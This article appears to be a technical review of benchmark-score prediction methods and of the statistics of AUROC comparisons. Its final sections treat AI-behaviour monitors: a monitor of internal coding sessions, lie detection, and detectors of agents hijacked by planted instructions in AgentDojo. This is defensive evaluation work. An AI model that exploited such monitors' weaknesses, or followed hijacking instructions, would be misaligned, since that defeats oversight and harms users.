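People usually want to evaluate a new model because it may be better than the existing ones. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models as the old ones and the top 30% as the new ones. The sample average did about as well as before, since it doesn't use the old models. Ridge regression's error on a random sample rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, and the version with 10,000 samples did worse than the sample average on all 19 benchmarks. On ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, they fitted the regression only to models below 80% accuracy. It still beat the sample average for new models in that range, but did much worse for stronger ones.

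Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the methods' dependence on similar models. The algebra of ridge regression suggests two more specific reasons. One is that the regression pulls its predictions towards the old models' average. Suppose a simplified version uses only the sample score, the old models average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best prediction then moves two thirds of the way from 50% to the sample score, because 100/(100 + 50) = 2/3. A model with a sample score of 60% gets a prediction of 57%, which is sensible because good scores are partly luck. But a new model whose true and sample scores are both 85% gets a prediction of only 73%.

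The other reason is that ridge regression ignores items that every old model failed. Such an item has the value 0 in every row of the training data, so its weight is exactly zero, and a stronger model that solves it gets no credit. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem, though it should reduce the first one by making the sample score more reliable. With 200 items, the regression's error was still 11.1 points, while the error of the sample average had fallen to 2.0, so sampling noise can't explain most of the regression's error.

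The two IRT methods did much better, helped by their rigid form. An IRT fit assigns a high but finite difficulty to an item that every old model failed, so a success on it raises the estimate of the new model's ability.

### How AIPW stays ahead of the sample average

Zhang and colleagues applied augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an older statistical method, to benchmark prediction. AIPW was the only alternative with a lower average error than the sample average for stronger models, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

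AIPW fits a separate ridge regression for each new model, with items instead of models as the training examples. The inputs are the old models' results on an item, and the output is the new model's result on it. After training on the n measured items, the regression produces a predicted result ŷ for every item in the benchmark. With N items in total, the estimate is:

estimate = (mean of y, measured items) + (1 − n/N) × [(mean of ŷ, other items) − (mean of ŷ, measured items)]

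The first term is the sample average. The bracket corrects it if the measured items look easier or harder than the rest. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items and the new model solves 40 of the 50 measured ones, a sample average of 0.80. The predictions average 0.80 on the measured items and 0.74 on the others, so the estimate is 0.80 + 0.95 × (0.74 − 0.80), or 0.743.

If all the predictions were 0.2 too low, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.54, and the estimate would still be 0.743 because the bias cancels. If the regression predicted the same value for every item, the bracket would be zero and the estimate would equal the sample average. AIPW is therefore consistent, meaning its error approaches zero as the sample grows, even if the predictions are poor.

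Better predictions reduce the variance of the estimate. The reduction relative to the sample average is at most ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. With 50 of 1,000 items measured and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by up to 24% and the typical error by up to about 13%. This is close to the 12.6% reduction in error that Zhang and colleagues measured for stronger models. The 30.4% reduction they measured for similar models would require a correlation of about 0.7. With 200 items measured, the reductions shrank to 12.4% for similar models and 2.3% for stronger ones.

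Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample with twice as many items. Their average errors support this for stronger models, where averaging 100 results gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 results gave 4.0. For similar models, though, three methods with 50 results had errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points, below the 3.3 points from averaging 100. The best method with 100 results and the sample average with 200 were almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.1 points.

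A test of whether similarity explains the errors measured how often a new model and the old ones succeed or fail on the same items, corrected for chance. Two models that each solve 80% of the items would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Ridge regression on a random sample tended to have larger errors for less similar models, and the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW showed the same pattern to some extent. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 results beat the average of 100 results overall, but not for the least similar models.

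### Hundreds of measured models or five

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced GP-IRT in *tinyBenchmarks* and reported clear wins over random sampling. They used results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, with about 296 of the models for training. Using 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, their best method was off by about two points on average. For a model with 65% accuracy, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions would be off by nearly four points on average.

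The method takes a weighted average of two estimates, one from the measured results alone and one from an IRT model. The weight on the measured results is:

λ = b²/(σ²/n + b²)

Here b is the estimated bias of the IRT model, and σ²/n is the variance of the average of n results. As n grows, λ approaches 1 and the method relies more on the measured results. This probably helps explain why the method did only slightly worse than the sample average in Zhang and colleagues' test with stronger models.

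Polo and colleagues also tested their method on the newest quarter of the models, and it still did well. But newer models on a leaderboard aren't always stronger, and many are variants of older ones. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) note that a later version of the leaderboard has thousands of models, most of them adapted from a small set of base models. The test on the newest quarter was therefore probably closer to interpolation than you would expect from the models' dates. Polo and colleagues warn that rapid increases in capabilities could cause errors.

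*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with only five measured models, and the advantage over random sampling disappeared. The table gives average errors in percentage points on 44 text benchmarks. The last column averages over six sample sizes between 2% and 50% of the benchmark.

| Method | 2% of the items | 50% of the items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
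| SparseEval, linear | 19.88 | 20.04 | 20.98 |
| SparseEval, neural | 12.53 | 11.80 | 11.87 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 4.72 | 6.52 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 1.45 | 3.65 |
| Random sampling | 7.37 | 1.05 | 3.47 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 1.10 | 3.23 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 0.85 | 2.92 |

SparseEval learns to convert the measured results into a full score. With results from half of the benchmark, its neural version was still off by nearly 12 points, while a plain average was off by about one. The linear version did even worse, so the neural form can't be the main problem. With only five models to learn from, a regression with dozens of weights can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which predict a sixth model's score poorly.

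BestRand, Ling and colleagues' own method, fits no weights. They draw a random pool of items four times as large as the sample they want and run the five old models on it. Then they draw 128 random samples from the pool and keep the one on which the old models' averages come closest to their averages on the whole pool. The estimate for a new model is its average on that sample.

Five models are enough for this because they share most of the error that BestRand corrects. If a sample is too easy, it is too easy for nearly every model. For a sample of k items from a benchmark of N, Ling and colleagues derive the standard deviation of the average error across M models:

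s = c·σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and ρ is now the average correlation between two models' results. As M grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero, but the first stays the same. With 50 of 1,000 items, σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.4, s never falls below about 3.9 points. Averaging over more models can't remove an error they share, but results from a few old models can reveal it. BestRand therefore corrects for the difficulty of the sample but not for the interactions.

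The number of measured models explains most of the conflict between these studies. Polo and colleagues trained on about 296 models, Zhang and colleagues on at least 63 in their first test, and Ling and colleagues on five. Ling and colleagues also varied the number of models, which provides the best evidence for this explanation. The methods that learn from past results improved as the number rose, and with hundreds or thousands of models, the strongest of these methods did about as well as BestRand.

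Five models is a convenient number for the researchers, since BestRand is their own entry in the comparison. They defend the choice by saying that complete results from many models are expensive to collect. This is true for a new or private benchmark, but a public leaderboard already has the results.

Ling and colleagues also tested the methods under several kinds of shift, including from weak models to strong ones and from old models to new ones. The average errors across the types of shift were 1.69 points for BestRand, 1.95 for random sampling and 2.36 for tinyBenchmarks. Every method that learns from past results did worse than random sampling under every shift, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' second test. Ling and colleagues' headline improvement of 21.8% under such shifts is relative to a group of competitors, and the improvement over random sampling alone is 13%.

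### Neural networks, regressions and shared abilities

*SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) compared flexible and simple learners on a related problem, predicting a new model's scores on some of a benchmark's datasets from its scores on the others. The learners were ridge regression, a nearest-neighbour method that averages the five most similar cases, and neural networks with one or two layers of 12 units. The table summarises the squared error over different numbers of known datasets, so lower is better.

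| Method | HELM (23 training models) | MMLU (63) | BigBenchLite (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.006 |

Subramani and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted, and they recommend more data and better regularisation. Having too few models can't be the whole explanation, because the networks did worst on MMLU, which had the most models. A network of this kind can approximate a linear function, so losing to a linear regression by a factor of 40 or more suggests that the training went badly. The result is a fair warning about using small networks without much tuning, but it is little evidence of what a carefully trained one could do. The average score of the training models on each dataset would have been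 a useful fifth method to compare.

Krumdick and colleagues found conditions in which a more structured model beat regression. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and repeatedly set aside 10 models at random to treat as new. They predicted each new model's average score on tasks it had not attempted, using its results on a limited number of items from other tasks. They call this extrapolation, but only the tasks are new in kind, because models chosen at random resemble the rest.

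Their predictor is a multidimensional IRT model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ_general + k·θ_special − b))

In the IRT model, each AI model has a general ability and a few special ones, and an item's loadings k determine how much each special ability counts. The product k·θ_special represents interactions with only a few numbers per model and item. Krumdick and colleagues compared the IRT model mainly with a ridge regression, which they refitted for each target task and each set of observed items. They call the regression a "strong and somewhat privileged baseline" because it is fitted specifically for the task it has to predict and the IRT model is not.

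The regression did best when all the observed items came from a single task or when it had very many items. When each method could choose informative items in advance, the multidimensional model led until the regression overtook it at about 1,000 items. An IRT model with a single ability did as well as the multidimensional one up to about 32 items. Beyond that, the multidimensional model did better, apparently because there was enough data to estimate a new model's special abilities.

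Choosing each item based on the answers so far reduced the multidimensional model's average error over 112 tasks to less than seven points after only 16 items. Part of that success is due to the choice of items rather than the form of the predictor, since the regression did better with randomly chosen items when the sample was large.

### New information from activations

All of these methods need results from several models, but a probe on a model's activations needs results from only one, because its training examples are questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations from before it began its answer to predict whether it would succeed. Their baselines were question length and a linear classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word frequencies weighted towards rare words.

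They tried both a linear probe and a small neural network on the activations. The difference between the two linear methods shows the gain from using activations, and the difference between the two probes shows the gain from a more flexible model. The AUROCs in the table are averages over three sets of mathematics problems. The Qwen models answered each problem once, while the answer from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the majority vote of five.

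| Model | Words, linear | Activations, linear | Activations, neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

In the first row, activations add 0.20 and the neural form adds nothing. Most of the other rows show a similar pattern with smaller gains. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-OSS with high reasoning, where the neural form adds 0.07 and 0.12. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that long reasoning changes the representation so that the signal remains but is no longer linear. But when they predicted the share of attempts that succeeded on competition problems, the neural probe did worse at high reasoning, with a rank correlation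 of 0.11 against 0.40 for the linear probe.

The question-length baseline scored 0.73 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, better than the linear probe and almost as good as the neural probe. On programming problems, the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, but the word-frequency baseline came closer to them than it did on mathematics problems.

The activations depend only on the question and the model's weights, so they may encode only how hard the question is for anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues could check this for the competition problems, because thousands of school students had attempted them. At all three levels of reasoning, the probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the problems' difficulty for students did, so the probe captured some information about the model itself. The item mean over other language models would be a harder baseline to beat, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test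 it.

### Predicting single answers from a new model

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, predicted whether a new model would answer a given question correctly. They ran the model on 100 reference questions and gave the results, along with a numerical representation of the given question's text, to a single predictor trained on many earlier models. One of their two collections had 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models, with the versions of GPT-4 as the new models. The other had 4,285 questions and 30 models from various companies.

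On questions similar to those in training, this predictor did nearly as well as one trained on the new model's results for the whole training set. It generally matched or beat two simpler alternatives, one that ignored the new model's results and one that ignored the earlier models. Random reference questions worked about as well as carefully selected ones, much as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

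All the predictors got worse on new kinds of question, and on four of the seven such tests, at least one simpler alternative beat the combined predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the combined predictor overfitted to the training questions. The features may also have been too weak, since even the predictor with the new model's full training results did badly on some tests.

The learning method for each split was chosen by its performance on separate validation data. Boosted trees were chosen for all five splits of the larger collection, and logistic regression for three of the four splits of the smaller one. This is consistent with flexible learners needing more data, but nine choices are too few to establish that, and the collections differ in other ways.

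In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the share of questions that a predictor can accept while the error rate among them stays below a chosen limit. Users can then see how many questions they can safely leave to the model, which they can't learn from an AUROC. Suppose a predictor ranks ten questions by expected success, and the model gets the first six and the eighth right and the other three wrong. With a 10% error limit, the user can accept the first six questions. With a 20% limit, the user can accept the first eight, since one error in eight is 12.5%. A constant predictor has to accept all ten or none, so it can accept none under either limit, because the error rate across all ten is 30%.

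The measure scores the model and the predictor together, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard provides results from 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for training and testing predictors. It uses results from 38 of those models on BIG-Bench Hard to test whether the predictors work on unfamiliar questions. Predictors may use the model's activations on the question but not its answer.

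### The conditions under which flexibility has paid

Methods with many fitted weights have beaten plain averages when they could learn from dozens or hundreds of models and the new model came from the same population. A public leaderboard can supply those old results for free. But if a company has a private benchmark, only five earlier models, and a budget for only a small sample, it will probably do better by balancing the sample's difficulty or running more items than by training a predictor.

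Evaluators can check in advance how well a predictor works on stronger models by fitting it to the weaker half of the models they have and testing it on the strongest, as Zhang and colleagues did. A predictor that fails this test may still be useful for comparing variants of existing models, such as successive versions during training, but evaluators should not use it to estimate the score of a model that may be the best so far.

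The right amount of flexibility also depends on how much the evaluator knows about the new model. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, describing the model with a single ability worked about as well as using several when only a few dozen results were available. With a thousand results, a separate regression for each task worked better than either. Activations have helped with far simpler methods, because a linear probe can learn from thousands of questions even if only one model is available. The evidence for adding a neural network is mixed here too.

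When it is unclear whether a new model will resemble the old ones, the safest design keeps the direct measurement and uses learned predictions only to correct it. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) works this way. Zhang and colleagues tested ten alternatives to the sample average, and AIPW was the only one with a lower average error than the sample average in both of their tests.

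## How large a gain must be to exceed chance

Suppose a new detector of risky behaviour has an AUROC of 0.87 and a simple baseline has 0.85. A different set of test cases of the same size would have given somewhat different numbers. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value for about 95% of samples.

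It is tempting to compute an interval for each predictor and check whether the two overlap. That check is too strict when both predictors scored the same cases. If the sample happens to include many blatant cases, both AUROCs rise and the difference between them hardly changes. The quantity to test is therefore the difference, which has its own standard error:

SE_diff = √(SE_1² + SE_2² − 2·r·SE_1·SE_2)

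Here r is the correlation between the two estimates across samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis for comparing two AI models on the same questions, and the same algebra applies to two predictions. With separate samples, r is zero and the last term disappears.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, extended Miller's work by measuring how much pairing helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired analysis and by 8 points in a paired one. Averaging each model's results over repeated answers to the same question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging also helps when a prompted baseline's suspicion scores vary from run to run, but the evaluator should average the AUROCs of the separate runs, because averaging the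 scores before ranking the cases would produce a different and probably better detector.

### The standard error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that medical researchers still use to plan studies, as in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*. For an AUROC of A, measured on n_r risky and n_h harmless cases, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_r − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_h − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_r·n_h)

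Q1 = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random risky cases both score higher than one harmless case. Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one risky case scores higher than two harmless ones.

For an AUROC of 0.85 with 50 risky and 950 harmless cases, A² is 0.7225, Q1 is 0.739 and Q2 is 0.781. The three terms in the numerator are 0.13, 0.81 and 55.59, and dividing their sum by 47,500 gives a variance of 0.00119. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.035.

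If the baseline and the new detector both have this standard error and their estimates correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0345 × √0.4, or about 0.022. The gain of 0.02 is then smaller than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, so these data can't distinguish it from zero. With a correlation of 0.97, the standard error would fall to 0.008 and the same gain would be significant, although the separate intervals would still overlap almost completely. The correlation therefore has to be estimated from the data. The usual way to account for it is to resample the cases with replacement, compute both AUROCs on each new sample, and measure how much their difference varies. The software described in *pROC* does this 2,000 times by default and keeps the number of positive cases fixed.

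The formula is an approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 datasets with a method that uses the actual ranking of the cases, and the two agreed closely. They differed most on the datasets with the fewest positives, which had eight and sixteen.

### The number of risky cases

The last term makes up nearly all of the numerator in the worked example. Dividing that term by n_r·n_h leaves roughly (Q2 − A²)/n_r, which doesn't depend on the number of harmless cases. The table shows the consequence, again for an AUROC of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.8.

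| Risky cases | Harmless cases | SE of one AUROC | SE of the difference | Smallest significant gain | True gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 9,500 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 200 | 950 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

Quadrupling the number of risky cases halves the standard error, while having ten times as many harmless cases barely changes it. A test set of 10,000 conversations can therefore be too small if only 50 of them are risky.

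The last column is larger than the one before it because a true gain of exactly 0.043 would come out above 0.043 in only about half of samples. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and 80% is a common target. To detect a true gain of 0.02 with 80% power, an evaluator with 950 harmless cases would need about 530 risky ones. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated similar requirements for medical tests with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 takes 909 cases in each group if the two tests' results correlate at 0.8, and 2,807 if they correlate at 0.3.

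Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With 50 risky cases, a true gain of 0.02 has about a 15% chance of reaching significance, and an estimate must be at least 0.043 to do so. If a literature were made up of such significant results, the published gains would be more than twice as large as the real ones.

### Clustered results

All of these calculations assume independent cases. Suppose five related models answer 1,000 items, producing 5,000 results. If the models share most of their training, they will tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so the fifth model's answer to an item adds little to the other four. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

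design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With five results per item and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 5,000 results are equivalent to about 1,470 independent ones. If the models always gave the same answers, the 5,000 results would be equivalent to 1,000 independent ones.

Items can form clusters, for instance when several questions refer to one passage. Miller found that adjusting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased it by only 10%.

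Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such adjustments against repeated draws from real results. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each math problem template, which differ in details such as the numbers. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Using a correlation estimated from other questions brought the coverage close to 95%.

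A tiny correlation matters if the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject, so a correlation of 0.001 would raise the variance by 86%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the design effect to the differences between neighbouring models in the benchmark's top ten. After this adjustment, 12,032 questions were too few to separate the models in three of the pairs.

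Whether to adjust for subjects depends on the claim. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and level. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects in these proportions therefore doesn't need to treat the subjects as a random sample.

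### Resampling by item and by model

The same reasoning determines what to resample when estimating the uncertainty of a gain.

| Resampled | Held fixed | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of the data | Items and models | The gain does not depend on how the researchers divided the data |
| Items | Models | The gain holds for similar items and these models |
| Models | Items | The gain holds for similar models and these items |
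| Items and models | Neither | The gain holds for similar models on similar items |

Clusters should always stay together. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. The same care applies to near-duplicate models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts missing benchmark scores and keeps only one row for each model that had results under several settings, because otherwise a model's scores under one setting could be copied almost directly from its scores under another.

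The results for coding agents show how much the width of an interval depends on what is resampled. For new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues report a margin of 0.123 with an interval of 0.122 to 0.124. They resampled 20 random splits of the same tasks, so the interval reflects only variation between splits, and more splits would narrow it even with no new tasks. When they held out a whole benchmark, they resampled tasks instead. The margin of their combined predictor on GSO was 0.082, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.149. On SWE-bench Pro the best margin was 0.125, with an interval of 0.101 to 0.147, so a margin of that size is probably real. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of agents.

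Wang points out that running a model again on the same questions shows how much its answers vary, but not how the score would change with other questions. Standard errors often seem to leave out a source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, a gain that appears to be two standard errors from zero is only one standard error away.

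Claims about new models are usually the hardest to support because so few models are available. In the lie-detection competition, access to internals improved EleutherAI's detector by 0.019 on average. Averaged over the two datasets, the gain was −0.004 for Nemotron, 0.043 for Qwen and 0.020 for Gemma. If these were three independent draws from a population of models, a 95% interval that accounts for the small sample would run from −0.04 to 0.08, regardless of how many conversations the team had scored for each model. Resampling the three models would understate this uncertainty, because the average of a resample can't fall outside the range from −0.004 to 0.043.

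### Selection and multiple comparisons

The standard error of a difference assumes the researchers chose both predictors without looking at the test scores. If they report the best of many versions, luck inflates its score, just as it does when a critic picks the best of many baselines. Suppose a test set has 50 risky and 950 harmless cases, 20 versions of a probe are exactly as good as the baseline, and their estimates correlate at 0.8. On average, the best version will appear 0.029 better than the baseline. With 200 versions, it will appear 0.042 better.

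Testing many versions separately makes a false positive likely. If 20 predictors have no real advantage, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but still limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05.

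Ge and colleagues applied Holm's method to six comparisons on new benchmarks. The three for SWE-bench Pro had p-values below 0.0002. The three for GSO had p-values of 0.0026, 0.0070 and 0.0280, which Holm's method multiplied by 3, 2 and 1 to give 0.0078, 0.0140 and 0.0280. All six stayed significant, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have multiplied the largest by 6, raising it to 0.168.

A correction can cover only the comparisons that researchers count, and they seldom count every layer, prompt and threshold they tried. A Bonferroni correction for 200 versions also raises the smallest significant gain in the running example from 0.043 to 0.080. It is usually better to choose a version on validation data and then compare it with the baseline once, on unused test cases. That single comparison needs no correction. If the team changes the probe after a disappointing result and tests it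 again on the same cases, those cases have become validation data.

Setting data aside also makes small gains harder to detect. If an evaluator has 50 risky cases and reserves half of them, and half of the harmless cases, for the final test, the smallest detectable gain rises from about 0.043 to about 0.061. The five-part procedure that Cantrell and colleagues used, nested cross-validation, avoids much of this problem because it tests on every case.

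Choosing the best of many methods doesn't always inflate its result much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of method and data transformation, and the best had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. Its median error was 4.83 points on 27 models that were each released after the data used to predict them, given five known scores per model. The two tests differ in several ways, but if the combination had won mostly by luck, it would probably have done much worse on the second.

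### Better than zero and better by a stated margin

Let Δ be the true difference between the new predictor's AUROC and the baseline's. The usual test compares these hypotheses:

H0: Δ = 0 and H1: Δ ≠ 0

Rejecting H0 when the estimate is positive supports the claim that the new predictor is better, but the improvement could be tiny. In one test, Ge and colleagues found a difference of −0.001 with a p-value below 0.0002. With enough data, almost any two predictors that aren't identical will show a statistically significant difference.

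To claim an improvement of a certain size, the researchers choose a margin δ before seeing the results and test:

H0: Δ ≤ δ and H1: Δ > δ

Researchers can reject the null hypothesis that the gain is at most δ if the whole 95% interval for the gain lies above δ. Suppose δ is 0.02 and the estimated gain is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, which gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.05. The new predictor is significantly better than the baseline, but these data do not show that it is better by at least 0.02. If the true gain is 0.03, showing that it exceeds 0.02 takes about nine times as many cases as showing that it exceeds zero, because 0.03 is only a third as far from 0.02 as it is from zero.

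Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen an interval of 0.01 to 0.05 can choose a margin of 0.009, knowing the whole interval lies above it.

A non-significant result does not establish that two predictors are equally good. The gain of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.022 is compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of 0.06. To show that the predictors are equivalent for practical purposes, the researchers must reverse the burden of proof:

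H0: |Δ| ≥ δ and H1: |Δ| < δ

Evaluators can reject the hypothesis that two methods differ by at least δ, at the 5% level, if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval in the example runs from −0.016 to 0.056, so with a margin of 0.02, the test was too small to show either a gain or equivalence. Critics of complex predictors who claim, for example, that a word list does as well as a probe also need an interval that excludes gains worth having. A small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't provide one.

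### Whether one margin could serve everywhere

In AI evaluation, a gain of 0.02 in AUROC means very different things at different baselines. Going from 0.60 to 0.62 removes one in twenty of the wrongly ordered pairs, while going from 0.97 to 0.99 removes two in three. For a baseline of 0.80, Emir and colleagues describe gains from 0.02 to 0.10 as ranging from the smallest that matter clinically to substantial ones. Pooling several models can also change a margin without changing how well a predictor ranks the items for each model. A universal margin, such as 0.02, would be easy to apply and would stop researchers from choosing a threshold that suits their result, but it would not account for these differences.

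Expressing the margin as a share of the remaining errors, or as an increase in simple baseline strength, would adjust for scale but not for how serious the errors are, which varies by use. Requiring a set number of standard errors would not work as a universal rule either, because even a tiny gain can equal many standard errors if the test set is large enough.

No single minimum gain seems defensible, but every evaluator can measure a lower limit on their own data. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. The equivalent for a predictor is training it several times with different random seeds and comparing the copies. If two copies of the same probe often differ by 0.01, then a gain of 0.01 from a single training run is no evidence that a new design is better.

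## How large a gain must be to matter when risky behaviour is rare

Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are risky. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a simple baseline catches 60% of the risky ones and a complex detector catches 80%, in a test large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The last row of the table adds a third detector that also catches 80% but raises a hundredth as many false alarms as the complex one.

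| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 1% | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Complex | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The last column is the detector's precision. With base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, it is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

About one in 168 of the conversations the baseline flags is risky. The proportion rises to one in 126 with the complex detector and to almost one in two with the strict one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even perfect recall would leave precision just under 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting break-ins to computer systems.

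A false-alarm rate of 0.01% may be realistic, since some monitors already raise very few alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which is at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None triggered the highest severity level. The monitor's recall is much harder to establish. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees may not notice the cases that are hardest to detect.

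### Equal AUROC, unequal detectors

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates up to 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's width. Raising recall from 60% to 80% throughout that range, and changing nothing else, adds just 0.002 to the AUROC. In the earlier calculations for an AUROC of 0.85, a gain that small was not significant even with 1,000 risky cases.

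Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different numbers of risky conversations at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose detector X scores 60 of the 100 risky conversations above every harmless one and scatters the other 40 at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. Detector Y spreads all 100 evenly through the top 40% of the harmless scores, so a risky conversation outranks 80% of harmless ones on average, and its AUROC is also 0.80. At a 1% false-alarm rate, X catches 60 risky conversations and Y catches two or three. Y does better only if the developer can review hundreds of thousands of conversations. At a 40% false-alarm rate, Y catches all 100, while X catches 76.

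Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found a real case of this kind in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. They ran it on two language models, using data from AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted instructions meant to hijack agents. The last column assumes that attackers hijack 2% of sessions.

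| Language model | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The AUROCs differ by only 0.004, but the Claude version has less than a quarter as many false alarms. Comparing the two at exactly the same recall might narrow the gap in false alarms somewhat.

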